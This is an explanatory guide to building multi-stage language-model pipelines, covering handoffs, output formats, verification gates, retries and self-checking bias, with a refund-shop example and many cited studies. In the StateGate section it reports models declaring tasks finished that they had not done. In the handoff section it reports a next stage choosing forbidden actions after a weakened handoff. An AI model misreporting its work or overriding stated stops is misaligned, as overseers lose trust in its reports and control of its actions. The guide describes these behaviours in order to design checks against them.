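### Placing a cut

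A good place to cut is where the model has a result it can state completely and the developer can test. The refund shop's first stage meets both conditions, because the order facts fit in a few lines and code can compare most of them with the order database. A cut halfway through choosing the policy clause would be much worse, because the handoff would have to include an unfinished comparison of clauses 4 and 5, and the shop would have nothing definite to test.

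For long tasks, there is also a rough way to calculate how often to cut. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, assume that a step becomes more likely to fail as the context grows. A fresh call avoids that cost but adds a handoff, which may lose information. If every step gets its own call, splitting wins once the number of steps exceeds

2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here k is the number of tokens each step adds to the context, s is the length of the handoff in tokens, λ is the extra risk of failure per token of context, and h is the risk that a handoff ruins the task. (Strictly, both risks are negative logarithms of success rates, which are nearly the same as failure rates when these are small.)

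Anchan and Sen illustrate this with k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The threshold is then 21.5, so splitting is better for tasks of 22 or more steps. If handoffs lost nothing (h = 0), splitting would be better for any task of two or more steps. With a handoff risk of 2%, the best number of steps per call for a long task is about √(2h / λk), which is between four and five, rather than one.

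They tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b keep a running balance through a long list of transactions. They measured the two drawbacks separately and predicted that splitting the work into groups of five transactions would do better than not splitting it once the list reached 10 transactions. Splitting did better at all three lengths they tried (20, 50 and 100), and its success rate was within nine points of the prediction each time. They didn't test lengths near 10, so the threshold is unconfirmed.

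The refund task has only four steps and a short letter, so a shorter context alone is unlikely to justify a cut. The benefit has to come mainly from the checks the cut makes possible.

### A lossy and a complete handoff

Once the shop has chosen a cut, it should list everything the next stage needs. A simple test is whether a person who saw only the handoff and the next stage's instruction could do the work. Here are two versions of the first two handoffs for the lamp, assuming that stage 2 has the policy in its instruction and stage 3 doesn't:

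| Handoff | Lossy | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 to stage 2 | Amounts: $80, $10. Days: 14. Question: refund due. | Lamp price: $80. Delivery: $10. Days since arrival: 14. Box: open. Request: return for a refund. |
| Stage 2 to stage 3 | Clause 5. | Clause 5 applies because the box is open and 14 days is within the limit of 30. Refund the price less 15%. Price: $80. Do not refund delivery. |

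The lossy version of the first handoff includes every number from the letter but leaves out the open box, so stage 2 can't choose between clauses 4 and 5. It also doesn't label which amount is for delivery. If a later stage adds the two amounts and subtracts 15%, the customer gets $76.50 instead of $68.

A handoff can also mention a problem without making clear that the next stage must stop. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer noticed that a document lacked security approval. The handoff called the approval a formality, and the next stage asked to send the document anyway.

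Sun and colleagues ran 64 weakened handoffs of this kind once through each of two model services. The next stage recognised the obstacle in 6.2% of runs and chose a forbidden action in 85.2%. They then added four items to each handoff: an explicit stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it, and a safe alternative. Recognition rose to 99.2%, and the next stage never chose a forbidden action. The explicit stop mattered most, since recognition reached only 40.6% without it. The office tasks were invented, and the next stage was instructed to trust the handoff, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

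The refund shop can use the same four items when a letter has no order number. Stage 1's handoff would state that no refund may go out yet, the order number is missing, the customer can supply it, and the reply should ask for it. If the handoff included only "order number not given", stage 2 might still pick a clause.

### JSON or plain text

If the model writes the handoff as JSON with named fields, code can confirm that the price is a number and that no field is empty. But some models reason less accurately when they have to produce the format at the same time. In an extreme case, Prajapati and Mohite's five-role pipeline scored 45.0% with JSON and 82.0% with plain text.

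*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX output on mathematics, science and logic problems. Six open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text and 57.3% when the prompt asked for one of the formats. When software also blocked every token that would have broken the format, the share of valid outputs rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Most of the accuracy loss therefore came from asking for the format, and enforcing it added a little more. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format.

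*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports a drop in accuracy for Haiku 4.5 that seems to contradict this result, but the drop came mostly from a long template and a low token limit. On hard mathematics problems, JSON lowered the model's accuracy from 88.7% to 52.5%. Lee and colleagues mostly asked for a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan's template also required the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Fan also capped responses at 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of them. With a cap of 8,192 tokens, accuracy recovered to 84.0%, and with a short template that had one reasoning field, it was 90.3%.

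That explanation doesn't cover every model. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% with the long template even though none of its responses hit the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first scored about the same in free text (89.3%) and JSON (88.7%). A later rerun with the long template gave 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the commercial service. A template can also be too short. GPT-4o scored 17.0% when its JSON had space for only the answer, compared with 56.3% in free text.

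Named fields can also improve a handoff. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, had models continue unfinished conversations, tool use and file work. GPT-5.4 scored 92.8 out of 100 with a structured handoff, 87.3 with a prose summary held to the same length, and 94.5 with the full history. Some of the summaries had been cut short to fit. On tasks where this didn't happen and both versions drew on the same information, the structured handoff scored 3.0 points higher.

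In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), a structured handoff protocol raised one model combination's score on a programming test from 61.42% to 97.64%. It made no difference to the two best combinations, which already scored 99.21%.

The mathematics results fit with this, since a list that kept the relationships lowered gemma-3-12B's score by only 2.5 points more than prose did. The content of the fields seems to matter more than whether there are fields. For most stages, it is probably best to let the model reason first and then fill in a few fields, with one free-text field for anything that doesn't fit.

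If a weaker model still loses accuracy, a second call can do the formatting. Lee and colleagues made 72 comparisons between this approach and formatting in a single call. The second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 comparisons and worsened it in two. It also adds another handoff, so the shop should keep the original text as well.

### Measuring one handoff at a time

The shop can find which handoff loses information by giving the original task to one later stage at a time. Here the original task means both the letter and the policy, because stage 3 can't learn what clause 5 grants from the letter alone. Suppose the four stages get 166 of 200 letters right when stages 2 to 4 see only the handoffs, and 176 when those stages also see the original task. Adding it only for stage 2 gives 175, and adding it only for stage 3 gives 167. Stage 2 accounts for nearly all of the improvement,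 so the handoff from stage 1 is the one to repair.

Nine extra letters out of 200 is a gain of 4.5 points, which could still be due to chance. Bu and colleagues also used 200 problems in their tests, and their typical 95% confidence interval extended about 5.5 points either way. The shop should repeat the comparison on more letters before it changes anything.

If the gain holds up, the shop can either add the missing facts to the handoff or keep showing stage 2 the letter. In the mathematics pipelines, re-grounding every stage raised the total number of tokens by a median of only 17%. But re-grounding makes errors harder to trace, because a stage that can read the letter may ignore the facts from stage 1. When the shop knows exactly what is missing, such as the condition of the box, adding a field for it is better.

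## Building the checks between stages

Once a handoff has named fields, a program can test them before the next stage runs. The most dependable checks use no model at all. The refund shop could choose from these:

| Check | Example | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and range rules | The price is a positive number | A plausible wrong price | Almost nothing |
| Recomputation by code | $80 × 0.85 = $68 | A wrong price or clause in the sum | Almost nothing |
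| Tests and solvers | The refund code gives the right amount for ten known orders | Cases nobody thought to test | Time to write them |
| Matching quotations | "the box is open" occurs in the letter | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim | Almost nothing |
| Repeated samples | Three runs all pick clause 5 | A mistake the model makes every time | One call per extra sample |
| A second model | Another model compares the letter with the clause | Convincing mistakes | One more call |
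| A person | An employee reads the letter | Occasional oversights | Minutes of paid time |

### Format and range rules

A format rule doesn't check whether a value is right, so it would accept clause 4 for the lamp. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from articles, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4 kept to the required format 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the correct ones. Some mismatches were harmless, since the scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American". But on the meeting transcripts, the best model got only 23.7% of values right.

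Forcing a model to keep to the format doesn't solve this. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's share of validly formatted function calls by 15.5 percentage points but its accuracy by only 5.5 points. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found that, in small models, enforcement turned some errors into valid but wrong outputs, which a format check accepts.

Format rules can also reject good outputs. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Amit Verma (2026) ran nine OpenAI and Anthropic models through a three-stage question-answering pipeline with a format check after each stage. One rule required identifiers to start with a letter, so it rejected "888_7th_avenue", a faithful version of a street address. Of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 28 failures, 18 were texts that slightly exceeded a length limit, and all 18 passed once Verma raised the limits. Checking how long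 the model's outputs usually are makes sense before setting a limit.

A rule covers only what the developer wrote down. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash label diagrams of how the claims in a text support or attack each other. The model never broke the rules for fields with a fixed list of values, but in a field without one, it entered invalid values in 24 of 112 diagrams.

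### Recomputation, tests and solvers

Code can redo arithmetic exactly. If stage 3 writes $72 for the lamp, a program that multiplies $80 by 0.85 will find the mistake. But it would also accept a refund based on the wrong clause, as long as the arithmetic was right.

When a stage writes code, the check can run tests on it. Tests usually accept some wrong code, because they cover only the cases someone thought of. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the automatic checkers developers use when training models. In one study, the original tests for a set of short programming problems accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those programs were wrong. Tests written by a model can instead reject correct code. In another study, 61.9% of model-written tests were defective and rejected a correct repair.

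A solver is a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from a set of formal statements. It could confirm that clause 5 follows from "opened" and "14 days", but not that the customer opened the box. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about the proof checker Lean, which can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

The model must also be able to pass a strict check. On one task in *Can You Check That?* (2026), a study of network automation, the best small model wrote a function that passed the tests for only one of eight inputs. The system ended up sending 75% of requests to a larger model.

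### Matching the output to its source

An easy way to catch invented facts is to make a stage copy the words it relied on and have code search for them in the original. If stage 1 records that the box was opened, it also has to quote the part of the letter that mentions it. The search should ignore differences in spacing and punctuation. It can't judge meaning, so it would accept "opened the box" as a quote from a letter containing "I never opened the box".

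Judging whether a source supports a claim usually takes a model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) describes a check that splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence for and against each one. On questions about Wikipedia articles, it caught every contradiction that Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch every contradiction. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to spot than inserted ones, and neither check can detect a mistake in the source itself.

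Checking without the source is less reliable. In *HALLMARK* (2026), three models judged whether citations were real and missed 27% to 34% of the model-written fakes. Catching some of these might require a lookup in a publication database.

### Repeated samples, second models and people

Running a stage several times and comparing the answers can expose random slips but not mistakes that the model keeps making, such as those on the hard moves in Checkers Jumping. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on 25.9% of MATH-500 problems and 73.3% of problems from a harder competition.

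A model can judge things that code can't, such as whether a clause fits an unusual request, though it may favour output it wrote itself. It is a poor substitute for code on checks that code can do. Bąba and Chudziak inserted structural faults into correct diagrams and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to find them. The model found nearly all of them, but it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct diagrams. When they asked three times about the same correct diagram, its verdict changed in 6.2% of cases. Code made no such mistakes and took a millisecond, compared with about 2.8 seconds for each of the model's verdicts. They recommend running code first, then a solver, and asking a model only about what remains. A person handles any cases that are still unresolved.

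People also disagree and miss things, so one person's verdict is an imperfect standard. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) compared models with human judges at finding faulty items in language tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with the judges on 90% of items but found only 39% of the faulty ones. It did about as well as one human judge and worse than a panel of three. When faults are rare, a checker can agree with people on most items and still miss most of the faults.

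### Turning a requirement into code

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to decide whether a requirement can move from the prompt to a program. The requirement needs a definite rule for deciding whether the output meets it, which excludes "be polite". The program needs stored evidence to inspect, such as a recorded clause number. The requirement also has to apply at a boundary between stages, where the program can run the check. Finally, the developer should ask whether the model still needs the requirement's sentence in the prompt for another reason.

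"Never refund delivery" meets the first three conditions, because the program can compare the refund with the recorded price before stage 4 starts. Stage 4 may still need the sentence to explain the refund to the customer, so the shop should keep it in that stage's prompt.

The program, rather than the model, should also record when a stage is complete, since models sometimes report work they haven't done. In the phone tasks of *SkillDroid* (2026), 8 of 57 failures came from a model declaring a task finished when it wasn't. In one kind of failure, the model opened a settings screen without changing the setting. StateGate lets the model write down what it claims to have done, but only the program can update the official record, and only after it finds the required files.

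Huang and colleagues tried this on a security audit with one hidden vulnerability. A version that relied on the model's own reports within each stage produced 25,232 readable files, analysed 19 of them and missed the vulnerability. With StateGate, the model analysed all 178 files it produced and found the vulnerability. The comparison covers only one task, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would help.

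StateGate also damages sample outputs on purpose to find gates that never reject anything. The refund shop could do this by giving its stage 2 gate an output that refers to a nonexistent clause 9.

### How often model-based checkers are wrong

A checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates can differ greatly, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Models often accept work they should reject. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), models judging feedback on 366 incorrect student programs accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. For the three best small models in *SLMJury* (2026), 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct.

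| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Models judging feedback, *Beyond Consensus* | Over 75% | Under 4% |
| Model judging MATH-500 answers, in Gupta and Joshi | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Rules comparing MATH-500 answers with a key, in Gupta and Joshi | 0% | 10.4% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers, in Gupta and Joshi | 2.0% | 39.2% |

As the last row shows, some models tend to make the opposite mistake. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as reviewers of hardware designs and found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. The shop therefore can't assume which mistake its checker will make more often.

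The rates also depend on which model wrote the output. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other visible errors, while stronger models carried an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution. False rejections were more common on hard problems, partly because the checkers worked out their own answers and got them wrong.

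Upgrading the model behind a stage can therefore make its checker worse, even if the checker stays the same. The checker itself can also change. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well leading models apply eligibility rules, a task much like picking a refund clause, and several results didn't hold when the same test ran six weeks later. The shop should measure both error rates on its own letters, and do so again after every model change.

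### How much to check at once

Short stretches seem easier to judge. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that models best distinguished right actions from wrong ones when they reviewed one or two planned actions at a time, and that longer stretches mainly made them reject more of both.

Checking small pieces also preserves more usable work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people judged that more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps on difficult math problems were correct, but that only 4 of its 72 complete solutions were. Checking each solution only as a whole would have rejected nearly all of them without identifying the correct steps.

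But a checker that has to find the first faulty step can also detect a real error and attribute it to the wrong step, a mistake that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) counts separately. Checking smaller pieces also doesn't give the checker better evidence. *Grading the Graders* (2026) notes that a check can be just as fine-grained whether it rests on known facts or on a model's opinion. For the refund shop, one check after each stage is a sensible starting point.

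### A gate on the clause

Stage 2 picks the right clause 92% of the time. Suppose the shop adds a gate after it that accepts 95% of right clauses and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 first attempts, the gate accepts 874 right clauses (920 × 0.95) and 24 wrong ones (80 × 0.30). It rejects the other 102, including 46 right ones.

If the shop repeats stage 2 until the gate accepts a clause, and the attempts are independent, the accuracy of the accepted clauses is

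aT / (aT + (1 − a)F) = 0.874 / 0.898 = 97.3%

Here a is the accuracy of a single attempt, T is the share of right outputs that the gate accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same expression for the highest accuracy possible with a checker that has these error rates. Replacing 92% with 97.3% raises the whole pipeline's accuracy from 83.1% to 87.9%. Stage 2 needs 1 / 0.898 = 1.11 attempts per letter on average, and the gate runs once per attempt.

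The gate's false acceptance rate is 30%, but only 24 of the 898 accepted clauses, or 2.7%, are wrong. *Can You Check That?* reports the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which ranged from 5.6% to 30.0% across its tasks. That share depends on how often the stage is right as well as on the check, so it isn't comparable with the rates in the table above.

The gate's pass rate isn't the stage's accuracy either. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw pass rate is too high when true accuracy is low and too low when it is high. If the shop knows both acceptance rates, it can correct for this:

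a = (pass rate − F) / (T − F) = (0.898 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.92

### When retries repeat the same mistake

The improvement to 97.3% depends on independent attempts. If stage 2 misreads the same letters in the same way every time, repeating it can't produce a right clause, but it does give the gate another chance to accept the wrong one. These are the results for 1,000 letters, with at most three attempts before a letter goes to a person:

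| After a rejection | Wrong clauses accepted | Letters sent to a person | Stage 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 24 | 102 | 1,000 |
| Independent retries | 27 | 1 | 1,112 |
| Same clause each time, new verdict from the gate | 53 | 28 | 1,144 |
| Same clause and same verdict each time | 24 | 102 | 1,204 |

In the third case, the retries more than double the number of wrong clauses that reach stage 3. Without a limit on attempts, every wrong clause would eventually get through, and accuracy would return to 92%. In the fourth case, the retries only waste money.

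Retries help in practice, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a software agent that solved 33.2% of problems on the first attempt. Five independent attempts at that rate would have solved 86.7%, but the agent's five attempts solved only 49.5% because it kept failing on the same hard problems.

An output that passes only after several rejections deserves extra suspicion. In the third case, 2.7% of the clauses accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 28% on the second and 84% on the third. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that false acceptances in programming tests also rose with the number of attempts. The easy problems passed early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts.

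Running the same check several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't necessarily help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers each pass the check on most calls. Majority voting then accepts more wrong answers than a single call does, and the highest possible accuracy falls from 56.1% to 50.0%.

### Repeating with or without the fault named

Seeing what went wrong did not help small models writing code do better on later attempts. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Yuvraj Verma (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight retries on programming problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 74.9% when it received only the original request again and 68.8% when it also saw its failed program. Adding the test results to the failed program made no difference. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were too close to show which condition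 was better.

The smaller models seemed to get stuck on their first attempt. Across the three sizes, a model that saw its failed program returned nearly the same program in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when it started afresh. A comparison with no retries would have hidden this, because feedback would have appeared to add 12 points to the smallest model's first-attempt score of 56.6%. The penalty from showing the failed program shrank as the models got better at the task, and it may be absent in current large models. Yuvraj Verma didn't test naming the fault without showing the failed program.

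Telling the model what went wrong probably helps it fix mechanical faults. In Amit Verma's pipeline, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because it put formatting marks around its JSON. After it received the error message, 240 passed on the second attempt. Verma did not compare this with plain retries, but they would probably have achieved little, since every first attempt had the same fault.

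The retry message has to state the real fault. In 32% of Amit Verma's retries, it reported only that the JSON was unreadable when the text inside also broke another rule, usually a length limit. In all 24 stages where Haiku ran out of attempts, its output had exceeded a length limit from the start. A program that removed the marks before checking could have reported the length problem immediately. Overall, 948 of 973 runs still finished.

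A list of rejected options can also make a model more likely to propose one of them again. In *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026), a history of earlier attempts had this effect on a Mistral model, but it made Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL-32B less likely to repeat a rejected option.

Whether to retry depends on how often retries correct wrong answers and spoil right ones, as well as on how well the gate finds mistakes. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzes replacing every rejected answer with a new one. If π is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, R the share of those that the retry corrects, and D the share of rejected right answers that it spoils, replacement helps when πR > (1 − π)D. In the paper's test, replacing 540 rejected answers gained only eight correct ones, mainly because the retries rarely corrected a wrong answer. The refund gate rejects 56 wrong clauses and 46 right ones,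 so R must be at least 82% of D for retries to break even.

### Going back or stopping

Sometimes the error comes from an earlier stage. If stage 1 wrongly recorded the lamp's box as unopened, clause 4 is the correct choice given the facts stage 2 received, so repeating stage 2 will keep producing it. A gate that compares the clause with the letter may keep rejecting it. The program then has to return to stage 1 and discard the output of every later stage.

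*AgentRewind* (2026) does this for software agents by restoring the conversation and the working files to the same earlier point, then adding a short note about what failed. Restoring only one could leave the model working with files that don't match its instructions. The refund pipeline is simpler because it only has to mark the later outputs invalid and rerun those stages. If it has stored every result, it can keep the ones from before the fault.

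After a failure, going back a short way can use less energy than starting over. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) interrupted agents with tool failures such as rate limits. Returning to the start of the interrupted turn used on average 6.5% more energy per completed task than the best option for each failure, while a full restart used 18.7% more. These were technical failures, so the result doesn't show that going back would correct a wrong judgement.

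The program should enforce the order of these responses and limit the number of attempts. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes repeating the failed step first, then changing it, and making a new plan only if both fail. StateGate repeats a stage with a list of what is missing and stops with a report when the attempts run out.

For the refund shop, a reasonable policy is to repeat stage 2 once, including the fault in the prompt if a code check found it. After a second rejection, the program can run stage 1 again from the letter, and after a third it should send the case to a person. A letter without an order number should skip all of this, because no retry can supply one.

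## When a model checks its own work

Asking the model that picked clause 5 whether clause 5 is right takes less compute than any other model-based gate. If the question comes in the same conversation, the model already has the letter and the policy in its context. But models often miss their own mistakes, even when they would catch the same mistakes elsewhere.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

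In 2023, Self-Refine had a model criticise and revise its own output, and its developers reported gains. But later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by Jie Huang and colleagues, found that without outside feedback, models didn't improve their answers to reasoning problems and often made them worse. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which prompted models successfully corrected themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

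*MatSciBench* (2025) shows the same problem on materials science questions. When five models without a reasoning mode reviewed their own answers, they made 342 worse and 233 better. They lost the most accuracy on easy questions, where they had more correct answers to spoil.

These results don't show why self-correction fails. A model might lack the information needed to recognise its mistake, or it might have that information and not use it.

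### The same output in different places

To separate these possibilities, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the error, such as 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. In the other, Tsui inserted it into the model's own response and let the model continue. A model that corrects the first and not the second evidently has the knowledge it needs. Tsui measured this "blind spot" as

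1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's response) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 65.5% when it was in its own response. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, was about 33%. For 14 open-weight models without reasoning, the average blind spot over three problem sets was 64.5%.

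Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training data, which is mostly polished answers and rarely shows anyone correcting a mistake. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% applies to planted errors. Tsui also collected errors that small models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the models saw these errors as input, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving an output to a new message may therefore help much less in a real pipeline than the 64.5% suggests.

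In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied how models rate their own work rather than how they correct it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on tasks that included writing code and using a computer. They kept each output the same and varied whether the model rated it in a new context, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in the response that produced it.

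For code patches written by GPT-5, correctness ratings had an AUROC (a measure of how well they ranked working patches above broken ones) of 0.99 in a new context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which is a serious problem for a gate meant to stop broken patches. These figures come from one coding test, and the effect varied in size across models and tasks.

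Telling the model who wrote the code had little effect. Khullar and colleagues told the model that it had written a patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author, and the average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Adding "a colleague wrote this" to the prompt therefore won't fix a self-check. They also varied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning allowance, and longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

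A new context does not guarantee a good review. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a new session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The new session raised fewer false alarms, but the overall difference could easily be due to chance. Asking for a second review in the original session was clearly worse than asking for a review in a new session. Since the errors were planted, the experiment may understate how much a new session helps a model find its own mistakes.

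### Errors that survive a new context

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still favour their own errors when every check runs in a new context and doesn't reveal which model wrote the answer. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then judged the wrong answers of all six, including its own, for a total of 122,364 judgments.

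This design separates a model's preference for its own errors from two simpler explanations. Some models accept almost anything, and some write wrong answers that any checker is likely to accept. After adjusting for both, Jin and colleagues found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer (the chance of accepting it divided by the chance of rejecting it) were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the checker had written it. A model that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

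The checkers were poor even apart from this preference. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted about 71% of the wrong ones. These were small models reading medical images, which is an unusually hard case, so the rates may not apply to a stronger model reading a refund policy.

### Position, familiarity and missing knowledge

At least three things could make a model accept its own mistake. The first is *position*, because the output appears in the model's own part of the conversation. The second is *familiarity*. A model finds its own text more predictable, and earlier work linked predictability to higher ratings. The third is *missing knowledge*. A model that doesn't know that opening the box rules out clause 4 may pick that clause and then approve it, wherever the clause appears in the conversation.

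| Experiment | Position | Familiarity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsui | Large effect on planted errors | Same text in both positions | Can't explain the gap, but may explain many natural errors |
| Khullar and colleagues | Clear effect on ratings | Seems to strengthen the effect of position | Same model and output in every position |
| Jin and colleagues | Same for every answer | Possible cause | Possible cause |

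Experiments by Tsui and by Khullar and colleagues both show that position matters, because they change the position of a text while keeping its wording the same. Tsui's design can't separate the effect of a message's label from the effect of its position in the sequence, since both change together.

The text's position in the conversation probably doesn't fully explain Khullar and colleagues' results. In the coding test, when one model rated another's code, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even with the code placed in the rater's own part of the conversation. The bias was strongest when the model had written the output itself, so it seems to respond to something in the text as well as to the text's position.

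Jin and colleagues' experiment rules out position, leaving familiarity and missing knowledge as possible explanations. Familiarity probably plays some part, since the models also accepted their own correct answers more readily than those of others. But this preference was on average seven percentage points stronger for wrong answers. The difference was unclear for most individual models.

Jin and colleagues also had the models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. On a sample of about 1,500 wrong answers, the models repeated the same error or a compatible one roughly three quarters of the time, and got only 8% right. Familiarity with the first answers can't explain this. The models probably lacked the knowledge or visual ability to answer correctly. Jin and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the preference itself.

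A model may also be less likely to change a wrong answer that is plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model shown wrong answers from an outside source changed its answer 75% of the time when the wrong answer was plausible and 93% of the time when it was clearly wrong. A model is likely to find its own mistakes plausible.

### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models are much better at recovering from a planted error. Tsui found that they had little or no blind spot. After an error in its own response, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time with its reasoning mode off and 84.3% of the time with it on.

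This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning did not consistently help. Tsui measured whether a model recovers from errors while it is still working, and Khullar and colleagues measured how it rates a finished output. A model can be good at correcting itself as it works and still rate the finished output too generously.

Reasoning models also seem to correct few of their own errors. *First Try Matters* (2025), which covers eight reasoning models, reports that in most cases fewer than 2% of the reflections after a first answer changed a wrong answer to a right one. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the formatting.

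A separate self-check may add little. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of problems and calculated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering until a checker accepted an answer. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family and smallest when a model checked itself.

The recent reasoning models gained almost nothing from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

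Tools have made a bigger difference. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten models that could run commands on a computer. They identified the first complete solution in each run, tested it separately, and compared the result with the model's own check:

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete solution correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 31.9% |
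| Wrong solutions detected | 49.6% | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| Solutions correct when the check found no error | 64.2% | 67.3% | 51.5% |
| Detected errors repaired | 75.5% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| Final solution correct | 78.7% | 77.5% | 57.3% |

Accuracy rose by an average of 25 points between the first complete solution and the final one, far more than in the early results on self-correction, presumably because a failed program or an error message gives the model new information. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but a passed check was weak evidence that the solution worked. Errors reported by these self-checks are therefore a much more reliable basis for a gate than passes.

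The stronger models detected a smaller share of their own wrong solutions than the average model did. This may be because they made fewer obvious mistakes, a pattern Zhou, Xu and colleagues found when models checked one another's mathematics.

### Separating the checker from the writer

The simplest precaution is to check each output in a new context, with the output in the user's message. For the refund shop, this means a separate call containing the letter, the policy and the chosen clause. The program shouldn't pass the identifier that attaches the earlier conversation, because the clause would then also appear in the model's own turn.

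The checker still needs every requirement that the output has to meet. Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, planted defects in 47 software design documents and had Claude Opus review them in new sessions, with or without the conversation that had led to the design. The documents alone were enough for visible defects, but not for the others:

| Defect | Document only | Document and conversation |
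|---|---|---|
| Visible in the document | 88.4% found | 87.5% found |
| An agreed decision left out | 62.4% found | 94.8% found |
| Conflict with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 0.2% found | 98.3% found |

If an employee has already promised a customer a full refund for an opened lamp, the refund checker can't determine this from the letter and the policy, so the shop should copy the promise into the checker's input. Copying only the requirements is probably safer than including the whole conversation, although including it didn't measurably harm Farrag's reviews.

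Splitting the review itself into stages didn't help. Without the conversation, a five-stage review found 44.9% of all the planted defects and took about nine minutes per document. A single reviewer found 50.4% in under two minutes.

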